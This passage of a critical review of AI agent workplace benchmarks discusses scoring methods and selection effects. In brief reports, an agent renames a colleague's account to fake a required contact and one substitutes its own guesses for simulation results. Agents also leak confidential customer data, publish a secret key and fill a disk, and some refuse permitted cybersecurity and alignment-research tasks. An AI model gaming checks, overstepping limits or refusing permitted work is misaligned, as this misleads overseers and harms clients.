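Yi and colleagues gave agents a second attempt at failed jobs, with feedback like the comments a client might send back on a poor draft. The freelancer who graded the work marked each criterion as passed or failed and explained why. The agent received these comments along with its earlier submission.

| Agent | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs that then passed |
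|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Feedback raised completion rates by 11 to 14 percentage points. GPT-5 gained the most in relative terms, at 71%, and Sonnet 4 the least, at 29%, mostly because GPT-5 started lower. Sonnet 4 completed the largest share of the jobs it retried after failing. Agents did not retry every failed job, and the gains might have been slightly larger if they had.

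It is much less clear that the comments caused the gains, because agents are inconsistent and some would have passed on a second attempt without help. Yi and colleagues did not compare the results with second attempts made without comments, and they list this among the study's limitations.

The lack of a comparison with second attempts made without comments could matter a lot. If GPT-5 had the same 19.6% chance of completing any job on any attempt, a second attempt without comments would succeed on 19.6% of the jobs it had failed. The observed figure with comments was 19.0%. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 19.9%, against an observed 18.0%. Real jobs differ in difficulty, and the ones an agent has already failed are harder than average, so second attempts without comments would surely have succeeded less often than this calculation suggests. The comments therefore probably helped, but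 the study doesn't establish by how much. Yi and colleagues also did not measure how often two graders would agree, so some jobs may have passed on the second attempt only because the grader was more lenient.

The researchers also ran a third attempt with Sonnet 4 and fitted a curve to its results. The curve implies that Sonnet 4 could complete at most 57% of the jobs, however many times it tried. This estimate is weak because the curve has three adjustable parameters and they fitted it to only three data points, so it would have matched almost any results. They describe the curve as rough.

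Whether feedback is worth paying for depends on the value of the job. Yi and colleagues set the expected value of a method at s × V − c, where s is its chance of success, V is the value of the finished job and c is the cost of the method. An expensive method with costs c₂ and success rate s₂ beats a cheap one with c₁ and s₁ when

V > (c₂ − c₁) ÷ (s₂ − s₁)

Feedback raised GPT-5's completion rate by 14 percentage points. If the expert's time added $14 to the average cost of a job, feedback would pay for itself on jobs worth more than $100 ($14 ÷ 0.14). In this calculation a failed job is worth nothing, but in practice a bad deliverable can do harm if the client doesn't notice the flaws. The calculation also depends on someone being able to tell which jobs failed, which took three people per project on the Remote Labor Index.

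### Demand for freelancers

AI could reduce the demand for freelancers even if no agent can finish a whole project. A client might draft an article with ChatGPT and pay an editor for an hour instead of paying a writer for five. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They rated each type of work's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone do in half the time or less, at the same quality. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, contracts in translation, the most exposed type of work, fell by about 7.0% relative to work with no exposure, and by 9.6% in the last four quarters. In those quarters, demand in exposed work also shifted more strongly towards cheaper freelancers. The sample leaves out anyone who had closed their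 account by March 2026, so the true decline may be larger.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, gives a more mixed picture. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of 63 types of work fitted a simple pattern of replacement, losing share on Upwork if they were relatively common in ChatGPT conversations and gaining share if they were relatively rare. Job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall, while the share for video and animation, where agents do badly on the Remote Labor Index, rose by about a third. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related jobs worked about 41% more hours in their first 90 days than those hired for other jobs of the same type, at almost the same hourly rate. Chin and colleagues suggest that clients order bigger projects when individual steps become cheaper,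 but their comparisons do not establish cause.

So demand probably can shift when AI does only parts of a job, and it may rise or fall. The falls in writing and translation are the clearest evidence of lost work, but AI may be doing some of those jobs whole, so they don't settle whether doing only parts of a job reduces demand. Chin and colleagues suggest that people may use ChatGPT to draft blog posts and product descriptions that they would otherwise have commissioned. Upwork expects more work to be lost. According to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, the company cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million and assumed faster automation by AI, although a weak labour market and fewer visitors from Google search also hurt its business.

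## Simulated companies and office software

Office workers rely more than freelancers on colleagues, shared files and company software. Few companies would give an untested agent access to all of these, so researchers build simulated workplaces with working websites, made-up records and staff played by language models. One of the most detailed is TheAgentCompany, a simulated software start-up released in December 2024. In *The Agent Company*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) gave agents 175 tasks, of which the best agent initially completed 24.0%.

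### The company and its staff

The agent has a work computer with a browser, a code editor and a command line, and access to four internal websites: GitLab for the company's code, ownCloud for files and office documents, Plane for task lists and RocketChat for conversations. All four are real open-source programs that the researchers run on their own machines, which lets them restore the whole company to the same state before each run.

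The staff list has 17 simulated colleagues, including a chief technology officer, a finance director and a human resources manager. Each has a written profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays all of them. In one task, the agent has to arrange a meeting between two engineers. One says she is free on Wednesday and Thursday, the other only on Thursday, and the agent has to go back and forth between them until both accept a time.

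Xu and colleagues used a US government database of occupations to choose the kinds of task, looking for jobs that employ many people at high salaries and need no physical work. Twenty students, engineers and project managers then spent about 3,000 hours writing the tasks. In a typical finance task, the agent fills in part of a tax form using the company's accounts and the official instructions, and asks the finance director about two ambiguous questions. It earns five points for answering all 16 questions on the form correctly and three for contacting the right person.

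People tested every task to make sure it could be done. But Xu and colleagues did not measure how often an ordinary employee would succeed, so there is no human score to compare with the agents'.

### Partial credit at TheAgentCompany

Each task has several checkpoints worth different numbers of points. The partial score for a task is

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

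where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues work through a task in which the agent has to close a sprint (a short planning period in software work) for a database project:

| Checkpoint | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Move unfinished items to the next sprint | 2 of 2 |
| Notify the people responsible for them | 1 of 1 |
| Download the code and measure how much of it the tests cover | 1 of 2 |
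| Write and share a summary report | 0 of 2 |
| Revise the report after the project manager's comments | 0 of 1 |

The agent downloaded the code but failed to run the measurement and never got to the report. It earned 4 of 8 points, so its partial score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0, or 25%.

The formula halves the credit for unfinished tasks, so these partial scores are lower than a simple count of points would give. Averaged over all tasks, the plain share of points is twice the partial score minus the full completion rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at first, had a partial score of 34.4%, so it earned about 45% of the points on an average task. It earned only about 27% on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses.

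### Results by department

In 2025 Xu and colleagues added newer models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 30.3% of tasks with a partial score of 39.3%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 26.3% and 36.4%. The newer models also ran in a newer version of the scaffold, OpenHands, which may account for some of the gain.

| Department | Tasks | Completed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
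|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69 | 21 (30%) | 26 (38%) |
| Project management | 28 | 10 (36%) | 11 (39%) |
| Human resources | 29 | 7 (24%) | 10 (34%) |
| Data science | 14 | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) |
| Administration | 15 | 0 | 2 (13%) |
| Finance | 12 | 1 (8%) | 1 (8%) |
| Other | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |
| All | 175 | 42 (24%) | 53 (30%) |

Agents did better at engineering, which takes people years to learn, than at filling in forms and spreadsheets. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is partly because developers have concentrated on coding, which has well-known benchmarks and plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative and financial records private. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the agents had trouble with the office software. Gemini completed 9 of the 70 tasks that needed ownCloud, the website for office documents, compared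 with 44 of the other 105.

Scores for 2026 are hard to find. AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company* (2026), a web page that lists models' scores beside their prices, ranks DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first with 52.4% as of October 2026. The page doesn't specify whether this is a full completion rate or a partial score, and the two can differ by ten points on this test. Only nine of the site's 395 models have any score, and the top three all came out in 2025. The leading models of late 2026 might do much better, but the 52.4% score is too poorly documented to treat as the next point in a trend.

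### Pop-ups, colleagues and invented shortcuts

Some of the failures on ownCloud had little to do with office work. The site opens with a welcome message that a person would close by clicking the "x". The OpenHands agent, which reads web pages as text, got stuck on this message in many tasks. Another scaffold, OWL RolePlay, lets the agent browse by sight. It had less trouble with the message but clicked on the wrong things more often and got lost in complicated pages. With GPT-4o, agents completed 8.6% of tasks in OpenHands and 4.0% in OWL, which also used a second OpenAI model. The 2025 scores probably understate what the models could do with a better browser, though nobody has measured by how much.

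Xu and colleagues also conclude that agents lack social skills. In their example, an agent asks a colleague called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommends Chen Xinyi, and the agent declares the task finished without contacting her. (Alex describes her as a member of the frontend team, but the staff list has her as the human resources manager, so the simulated colleague may have made a mistake too.)

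The scores support this conclusion less than the anecdote does. Gemini completed 29% of the tasks that required RocketChat, almost the same as its 30% overall. Among weaker models, GPT-4o did worse on chat tasks than overall, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better. All three had much more trouble with the office software than with the simulated colleagues.

In one unusual failure, an agent could not find the person it was supposed to question on RocketChat, so it took a shortcut and renamed another user to match. A grader that checked only for a message to someone of that name might have passed this, and any test graded by a program carries this kind of risk.

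### Customers who don't explain everything at once

Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records, built its own simulation, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). It consists of two Salesforce databases filled with invented records, one for a company that sells to other businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. Agents had to do 19 kinds of task, such as routing a customer's complaint to the right queue or checking whether a quote broke company rules. They searched the records by typing queries, so they didn't have to deal with pop-ups.

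Each agent did the tasks in two ways. In the single-turn version, it received everything it needed in one message. In the multi-turn version, a language model played a user who revealed the details bit by bit, so the agent had to ask. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the nine models, had these success rates:

| | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Company selling to businesses, all skills | 54.1% | 35.1% |
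| Company selling to consumers, all skills | 58.3% | 30.0% |
| Company selling to consumers, set procedures only | 90.0% | 40.0% |

The headline figures in the paper, 58% and 35%, come from different companies. The last row is the most telling. The agent followed a procedure correctly nine times in ten, which makes it look ready for use, but it succeeded only four times in ten when it first had to find out what the customer wanted.

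Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini's failed conversations and found that the simulated customer had made a mistake in one, while the agent had not obtained all the information it needed in nine. This small sample suggests that the agent, rather than the simulated customer, was usually at fault. Better models also tended to ask more questions.

The researchers then had users ask for information they should not have, such as another customer's order details or the company's unpublished pricing strategy. Gemini refused 0.4% of these requests, and the other models refused about as rarely. The agents' standard instructions contained no rule about confidentiality. A new employee might not know that the pricing strategy was secret either, but would probably hesitate to share another customer's order details.

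An explicit rule raised Gemini's refusal rate for improper requests to 24.2%, but its success on ordinary customer questions fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between confidentiality and getting the work done. The evidence for a trade-off is thin in the single-turn version, where success on ordinary work fell by less than one percentage point, if at all, for seven of the nine models. In the multi-turn version, seven of the nine got worse at ordinary work, one of them by 11 points. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

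### Offices that change overnight

In TheAgentCompany, little changes unless the agent acts. *ClawMark*, a test released in April 2026, spreads each of its 100 tasks over two to six simulated working days and changes the office between days. Some changes appear in the morning's instructions. Others, such as new numbers in a spreadsheet or a moved calendar entry, are unannounced, and the agent will notice them only if it checks again.

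In one ClawMark task, the agent handles an insurance claim for a warehouse fire. On one of the days, someone has replaced the rate table and added a log from the warehouse's sensors without telling the agent. The agent must not approve or reject the claim until the fire department's final report arrives. ClawMark calls a rule like this a red line and gives it extra weight in the score.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest weighted score, 75.8%, but met every requirement on only 14 of the 100 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.6% and fully completed 20. Each model did the tasks only once, so the difference between 14 and 20 could be due to chance.

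On the 73 three-day tasks, six of the seven models did worse on the second day, when the first outside changes arrived. Opus 4.6 fell from 80.6% to 69.0%, and most models recovered only slightly on the third day. The ClawMark team attributes the drop to the changes, but it did not run the same tasks without them, so the second day's work may just have been harder.

The individual checks are better evidence. Agents failed 31.6% of all checks but 56.5% of those that tested whether they had noticed a silent change. They also failed 53.6% of the checks on whether they had recorded their results in the right system. This step matters because a claim isn't processed until the agent enters the payout, even if it has calculated the amount correctly. There were more recording checks than silent-change checks, and they produced three times as many failures.

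Project management was the hardest of ClawMark's 13 areas, and every model scored below 44% on it. In TheAgentCompany, it was one of the easiest departments. The same label covers very different work in different simulations, so a company cannot use either test to determine which of its departments an agent could take over.

*Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, tests agents on 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. The agents work in simulated applications that keep the results of earlier work, and must pass each assignment to reach the next. Claude Opus 5, the best model, passed 47.7% of all assignments but completed the whole series on only 23.3% of tasks, even with one chance to revise failed work after feedback.

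The test is supposed to measure whether agents learn from experience, and its creators take the low completion rate as a sign that they struggle to. But the completion and pass rates alone can't show whether Opus 5 was getting better or worse as it went along. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would get much the same result, finishing all five 24% of the time and passing about 46% of all assignments, counting those it never reached as failures.

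### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, combines most of these difficulties in 108 long tasks. Agents work on a desktop computer with ordinary programs and 31 imitation websites, including a bank and an email service. To file an expense claim, for example, the agent has to read the company's guidelines, match receipts in the email account with card payments at the bank, and find the employee details in an earlier report. A new email may change the task halfway through, and when the records conflict, the agent is supposed to ask the user.

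The best agent in June 2026 ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It completed 20.6% of tasks and received 54.8% partial credit, the figures Clark cited. The same model scored 83.5% on the first OSWorld, which had two-minute tasks. Running it on the new test cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 per completed task.

Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the models compared completed any that take more than 163 minutes, though partial scores stayed high on long tasks. The agents could usually operate the programs, but they lost track of conditions, overlooked new messages and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort on correcting mistakes.

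Models with similar partial scores can complete different numbers of tasks. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and completed 13.0% of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 scored 48.9% and completed 18.2%. GPT-5.5 was cheaper and might be enough for a rough draft, but Opus would be the better choice for finished work.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. That is a partial score, and the corresponding figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%. Comparing it with Opus 4.8's completion rate of 20.6% would wrongly suggest that completion had more than tripled in three months. Even the comparison of partial scores is rough, because the test has changed since June. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software by themselves, used a release from August and only the 82 tasks that run offline.

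Astra's partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is a poor guide to how many tasks it finished, because similar scores on other tests have come with very different completion rates. GPT-5.4 scored 72.0% on ClawMark and completed 9% of the tasks. Astra scored 73.1% on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another test of long professional tasks, and passed 42.6%.

The reason is that tests differ in how much credit a failed task earns:

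| Test and model | Tasks completed | Credit over all tasks | Average credit on a failed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 48.3% | 26% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| ClawMark, Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 74.6% | 68% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, and TheAgentCompany's credit is the share of points earned, without the halving. ClawMark gives agents credit for avoiding certain actions, such as approving a claim too early, so an agent can earn some credit by doing nothing. The scores therefore don't show that Opus 4.6 came closer to finishing its work than Opus 4.8 did.

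### What a simulation can and cannot show

The main advantage of a simulated office is that researchers can reset it and give every agent the same files and starting conditions, which they could not do in a real company. ClawMark goes furthest in making results repeatable. Ordinary programs check the agents' work, and the team accepted a task only if scoring the same final state twice gave identical results.

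An agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task, even if the marking is repeatable, and most of these scores come from one run per task. Simulated colleagues add more variation. If Anthropic stops offering the version of Claude that plays the staff of TheAgentCompany, nobody will be able to repeat the original test exactly.

In a simulation, researchers can also see where a run went wrong and let agents do damage safely. On OSWorld 2.0, one agent published a project that included a secret key for a paid service. Another noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. A client who saw only the finished work would probably have missed both mistakes.

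The realism of the work is harder to establish. Xu and colleagues wrote most of their tasks from their own knowledge of such jobs. About 90% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 came from a small group of annotators who learned the professions partly from YouTube tutorials. Salesforce did ask experienced users of such software to judge its simulation, and about two thirds found the records realistic.

Simulated colleagues are probably the weakest part of these simulations. They answer promptly, know what their profile says, and have no work of their own. Real colleagues forget, disagree and go on holiday, which would make an agent's job harder, but they also notice when something looks odd. A real finance director might have asked why a tax form was half empty, and a real engineer would certainly have noticed that someone had renamed his account. It is therefore unclear whether an agent would do better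 or worse in a real office.

Mistakes in a simulation don't lose anyone money. When an agent approves a warehouse insurance claim before the fire report arrives, ClawMark deducts points according to a weight its designers chose. A real insurer might pay out ¥1.2 million on a fraudulent claim, and might then not care how well the agent met the other requirements.

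## Tasks written by working professionals

Students, engineers and hired annotators wrote many of the simulated office tasks, sometimes about jobs they had never held. Other teams have paid bankers, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to write the tasks. Scores vary even more across these tests than across the simulated office ones. In 2026 the best agents scored 74% on GDPval, about 30% on APEX-Agents and 12% on GDPx. On the hardest part of Agents' Last Exam, agents passed fewer than 1% of the tasks on average.

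Improvements in models can't explain this spread, because the 74% result dates from February and the 12% result from November. Most of the spread comes from how each team chose its tasks and defined success.

### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Experts wrote its 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. The occupations come from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. According to Brand and Burnham, about five people worked on each task, and a professional needs seven hours on average to complete one.

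In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote in Excel. It receives the client's request and a price list and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web. In another, it combines two field investigators' reports into a single report on an insurance claim. Most of GDPval is research and writing of this kind, whereas the Remote Labor Index consists of real commissions, mostly for multimedia work.

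Experts then compare the agent's deliverable with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or declare a tie. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the best official result, winning 60% of the comparisons and tying 14%.

The resulting 74% means that GPT-5.2 Pro did better than a typical expert on this test. Ties count along with wins, so with 14% ties, a second expert exactly as good as the first would win 43% of comparisons, lose 43% and score 57%, not 100%. In general, an equally good competitor scores (1 + t) / 2, where t is the share of ties. But a narrow loss counts the same as an unusable file, so the 26% of comparisons that GPT-5.2 Pro lost could include anything from a slightly clumsy letter to a quote with the wrong prices.

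The tasks also help to explain the high score. They come with only the files the agent needs, and they didn't have to be very difficult. The reviewers' basic requirement was that a task should seem to take substantially more than five minutes. Brand and Burnham don't mention OpenAI removing tasks that models could already do.

Some tasks may also become easier over time. More than half of the tasks depend on web research, and about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, but a newer model can look up what happened.

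OpenAI both runs the official test and makes the model that led it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has its own version, GDPval-AA, which uses only the 220 public tasks. Its Elo ratings come from an AI judge that compares the models' work. No human work is included, so the ratings rank the models but don't show how often any of them matches an expert. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked well above GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, and Brand and Burnham thought Opus might beat 74% on an official run.

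AI companies still often cite GDPval or its third-party version when they release a model. But *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, gives results on about 40 tests and none on GDPval. The Elo ratings of newer models can't replace the missing GDPval results, because they don't convert into a win-or-tie rate.

### APEX-Agents

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) at Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert contractors, went to more trouble to create a realistic workplace for *APEX-Agents*. They put professionals into teams, gave them roles such as partner or associate, and had each team spend 5 to 10 days on an invented project, with one expert playing the customer. The teams exchanged emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slide decks.

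The 33 projects each produced a "world" of files, with an average of 166 files per world. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do only by using those files, with 160 tasks each in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, taking the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of accounts. Like this one, 422 of the tasks require only a written answer. Agents did somewhat worse on the other 58, which required them to produce a file.

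The task writers estimated that a professional would need 1.82 hours per task on average. To check the estimates, Vidgen and colleagues had other experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch. These experts took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimated 1.70 for the same tasks, so the estimates were about a quarter too high. The check also revealed minor problems in a tenth of the tasks. Vidgen and colleagues don't report how many tasks the experts got right, so there is no human score to compare with the agents'.

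Google's Gemini 3 Flash marks the answers. It agreed with experts on 98.5% of the 747 rubric items they marked independently, far better than the automated judge did on the Remote Labor Index. Gemini 3 Flash also came first on the test, but it wrongly passed only one of 84 items sampled from its own answers, so there is little sign that it favours them.

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash completed 24.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 23.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Because each agent attempted every task eight times, the results also show how its failures were distributed:

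| GPT-5.2's results over eight attempts | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed every time | 11% |
| Passed at least once but not every time | 29% |
| Never passed | 60% |

GPT-5.2's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. It passed around 40% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, so perfect consistency would have raised its score from 23% to only around 40%. If it had had the same 23% chance on every task, it would have passed about 88% of them at least once and almost none eight times in a row.

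The scaffold may have caused some of those failures. Brand and Burnham point out that the agent had to manage a large set of special tools, many of which only did things it could have done by writing ordinary Python code. They suspect that a coding agent such as Claude Code would do better.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the best score to 30%. In June, the best score on LLM Stats was 33.5%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this is weak evidence of further progress because the site listed only three models, all with self-reported results.

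### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) released in June, uses much longer tasks. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already finished, which had typically taken days or weeks. It turned these into 1,490 tasks, of which 150 are public and 323 were still awaiting final checks. Many tasks need specialised software, for example to simulate plastic flowing into a mould or remove a green screen from a video.

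A task can only ask for results that a program can mark. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" because it has no single correct answer. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the maps and characters with the original. This makes the marking more reliable, but the agent never has to decide what would make a good game.

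Most tasks also have a gate, a condition that the agent must meet to earn any points. In one task, the agent has to transcribe an orchestral recording for 27 instruments and deliver a printed score, a MIDI file and a screenshot of the notation program. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file, but the grader could not confirm the other two, so the model received zero points and the grader never compared the notes. A client would presumably also have rejected the work because the printed score was missing. But the agent would have received zero points even if only the screenshot had been missing, which few clients would care about.

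On the mould simulation, Opus 4.7 set up the software correctly and earned 48% partial credit. However, it submitted its own estimates for some figures that should have come from the simulation. A grader with the correct values can catch this more easily than a busy client.

The widely quoted pass rate of under 1% is an average over many agents on only 38 of the public tasks. In the main comparison, four of the 15 combinations of model and scaffold passed one task each, and the other eleven passed none. Results on the other parts of the test were much higher, and all have risen since. The November scores below are all for Claude Opus 5.5 and come from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a leaderboard run by one of the project's funders.

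| Part of the test | Tasks | Best pass rate, June 2026 | Best pass rate, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (tasks agents can partly do) | 67 | 38.1% | 53.7% |
| Full-Spectrum (at least one task per field) | 55 | 23.6% | 32.7% |
| Last-Exam (the hardest tasks) | 38 | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| All public tasks, each counted once | 152 | 24.0% | 38.2% |

The Full-Spectrum score is probably the most useful of these because Sun and colleagues chose the tasks to cover every field rather than to be difficult.

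Later scores come from a revised version with 122 tasks, on which GPT-6.2 Astra led with 47.5% in late November. That score can't be compared directly with the 38.2% above, because the older GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% of the tasks in the original version but 42.6% in the revised one.

OpenAI reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on the original version. Like its OSWorld 2.0 figure, this appears to be a partial score, since it matches the partial credit that Snorkel AI lists beside the 34.2% pass rate.

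Sun and colleagues examined the failures of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. They conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents without it tend to write an improvised script when an expert would open the proper program. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the same model passed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in another scaffold, Cursor, and its specialist knowledge was presumably the same in both. Agents may also avoid graphical programs because they are bad at operating them.

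### Tasks chosen because models fail them

GDPval has the highest scores of these three tests, although its tasks take longer than those in APEX-Agents. One reason is that Mercor's experts could test their APEX-Agents tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro while writing them, and revise them in response. The paper describes this as a chance to "adversarially iterate". Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much such efforts made the tasks unrepresentative of actual work.

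A simple example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose an expert writes 90 tasks. An agent always passes 30 of them, passes another 30 half the time, and always fails the last 30, so its average score is 50%. The expert then runs the agent once on each task and keeps only the tasks it fails. This removes all 30 easy tasks and about 15 of the uncertain ones. The agent will pass 7.5 of the remaining 45 tasks on average, so its score drops to 17% without any change in the agent or the profession.

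A different agent, just as capable but with different weaknesses, would probably score more than 17%, because nobody had screened out the tasks it could do. The APEX-Agents results fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence at best for a selection effect. The three models that the task writers could test against all scored about 18%, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which were not available to them, scored 24% and 23%. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and should have done better anyway. The Gemini 3 Flash result is more surprising, because it is the cheaper version of Gemini 3 Pro and beat it by almost six points. But it also used about eight times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and Grok 4, which the writers also did not use, scored only 15%.

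If the effect is real, it also makes later progress look faster than it is. Some of the rise from 24% to 30% could have come from testing a model that the task writers had not tried to defeat.

Sun and colleagues describe the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam as workflows on which most agents score 0%. An average near zero is therefore almost part of the tier's definition. The tier is useful for detecting future progress, but it provides very little evidence about how often agents fail at ordinary professional work.

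Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) presented *GDPx* in November as a test of the most valuable uses of AI, such as chip design, quantitative trading and AI research. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip and AI industries, and built the test with 14 data companies. The best model scored 12%, and nearly all models scored zero in finance and law. Kan and colleagues discuss how hard it is to write fair tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. If that was their target, 12% is roughly what one would expect.

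Safety filters also lower some of the GDPx scores. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, and the test counts these refusals as failures. A refusal matters to a customer who needs the work done, but it is poor evidence of what the model could do. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those three fields.

Such scores reveal little about a whole profession, as the results in law show. In November 2026, agents scored about zero on the legal tasks in GDPx, while the best agent passed 46.0% of those in SnorkelLegal, according to Snorkel AI. Both tests are meant to measure legal work, and the agents were of the same generation, but neither score estimates the share of a lawyer's work that AI can do.

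### What the task writer has already done

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Before the agent gets a task, an expert has usually decided what needs doing, what the result should look like and what would make it correct. In APEX-Agents, the professionals spent days discussing their projects with a customer and with each other. The agent sees only the files they left behind and is instructed not to ask for help or clarification.

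Mercor's own survey of 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers indicates how much this leaves out. Respondents told Vidgen and colleagues that they spent 47% of their time on core professional activities and another 28% on meetings and other communication. Even the core activities included talking to customers and giving feedback to staff.

Of the 160 banking tasks in APEX-Agents, 157 involve valuing companies or building and testing financial models, and the other three are market research. In the survey, financial analysts spent 36% of their core time on financial modelling and data analysis, or about 17% of their total working time. If the analysts estimated their time accurately, an agent that scored 100% on the banking tasks would have shown that it could do about a sixth of the job. It might also speed up other parts of the job, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

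These benchmarks select hard tasks, which makes agents look worse than they are at ordinary work, but they also specify the tasks carefully, which makes agents look better. The two biases won't necessarily cancel out, and nobody has measured either for these tests. A random sample of what professionals were asked to do in a normal week, including the easy and unclear requests, would be a fairer test, but none of these benchmarks uses one.

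### How much of the economy the tests cover

Sun and colleagues also examined how much professional work agent benchmarks cover. They took the US government's list of occupations, grouped the suitable ones into 55 fields of computer-based work, and used an AI model to help match the contents of 16 earlier benchmarks to those fields. Thirteen of the fields had no tasks in any of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Fields covered, out of 55 |
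|---|---|
| GDPval | 16 |
| Remote Labor Index | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 6 |
| OSWorld | 5 |
| SWE-bench (repairs to software) | 5 |

The widely used computer tasks therefore come mostly from a few fields close to software, which may partly explain why good results on them carry over poorly to other tasks. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but 23.3% on 105 tasks from Agents' Last Exam that an agent can attempt from the command line.

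Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 fields on its list, but its makers drew up the list, and a field counts as covered if it has just one task. The revised version has 122 tasks, including two in law, two in education and one in the social sciences. An agent could get much better at legal work without its score on the two law tasks changing.

The 55 fields also leave out much of the economy. To choose them, Sun and colleagues had an AI model keep only occupations whose main output an expert could produce at a computer and check objectively. This left 117 of the 867 occupations in the US classification, or 13%. The share of US workers or wages covered could be much higher or lower, because some occupations employ millions of people and others a few hundred.

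Kan and colleagues think that broad coverage is the wrong goal. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models are worth a high price, so they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. This is a sensible choice for investors who want to know which AI company is ahead. But an agent that failed every task in GDPx might still be able to do much of an insurance clerk's work.

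## Organisations that tried agents on their own work

Employers need the work they assign and know what they would accept from their own staff, whereas people who write benchmark tasks rarely need the results themselves. Epoch AI gave agents its own work three times in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, asked the people who run well-known software projects whether they would accept agents' code. In both cases the judges were people who normally do or approve such work.

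### Three tasks from one researcher's job

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get agents to do his job and described the results in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). He thought benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers because those are quick to mark, and he was willing to give up some rigour to test agents on real work. He picked three tasks he expected to be hard for AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and counted a task as done only if he would use the result.

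The first task was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation. Visitors can change the model's assumptions and see how the economy might grow. Claude Code could read the research paper and the original site, and Ho specified the graphs he wanted. Claude Code built a working website with the wrong numbers. For example, world output grew far more slowly than in the official simulation. The site also lacked the feature for comparing two sets of assumptions. Ho guessed that a person who knew the paper would need several days to do the job.

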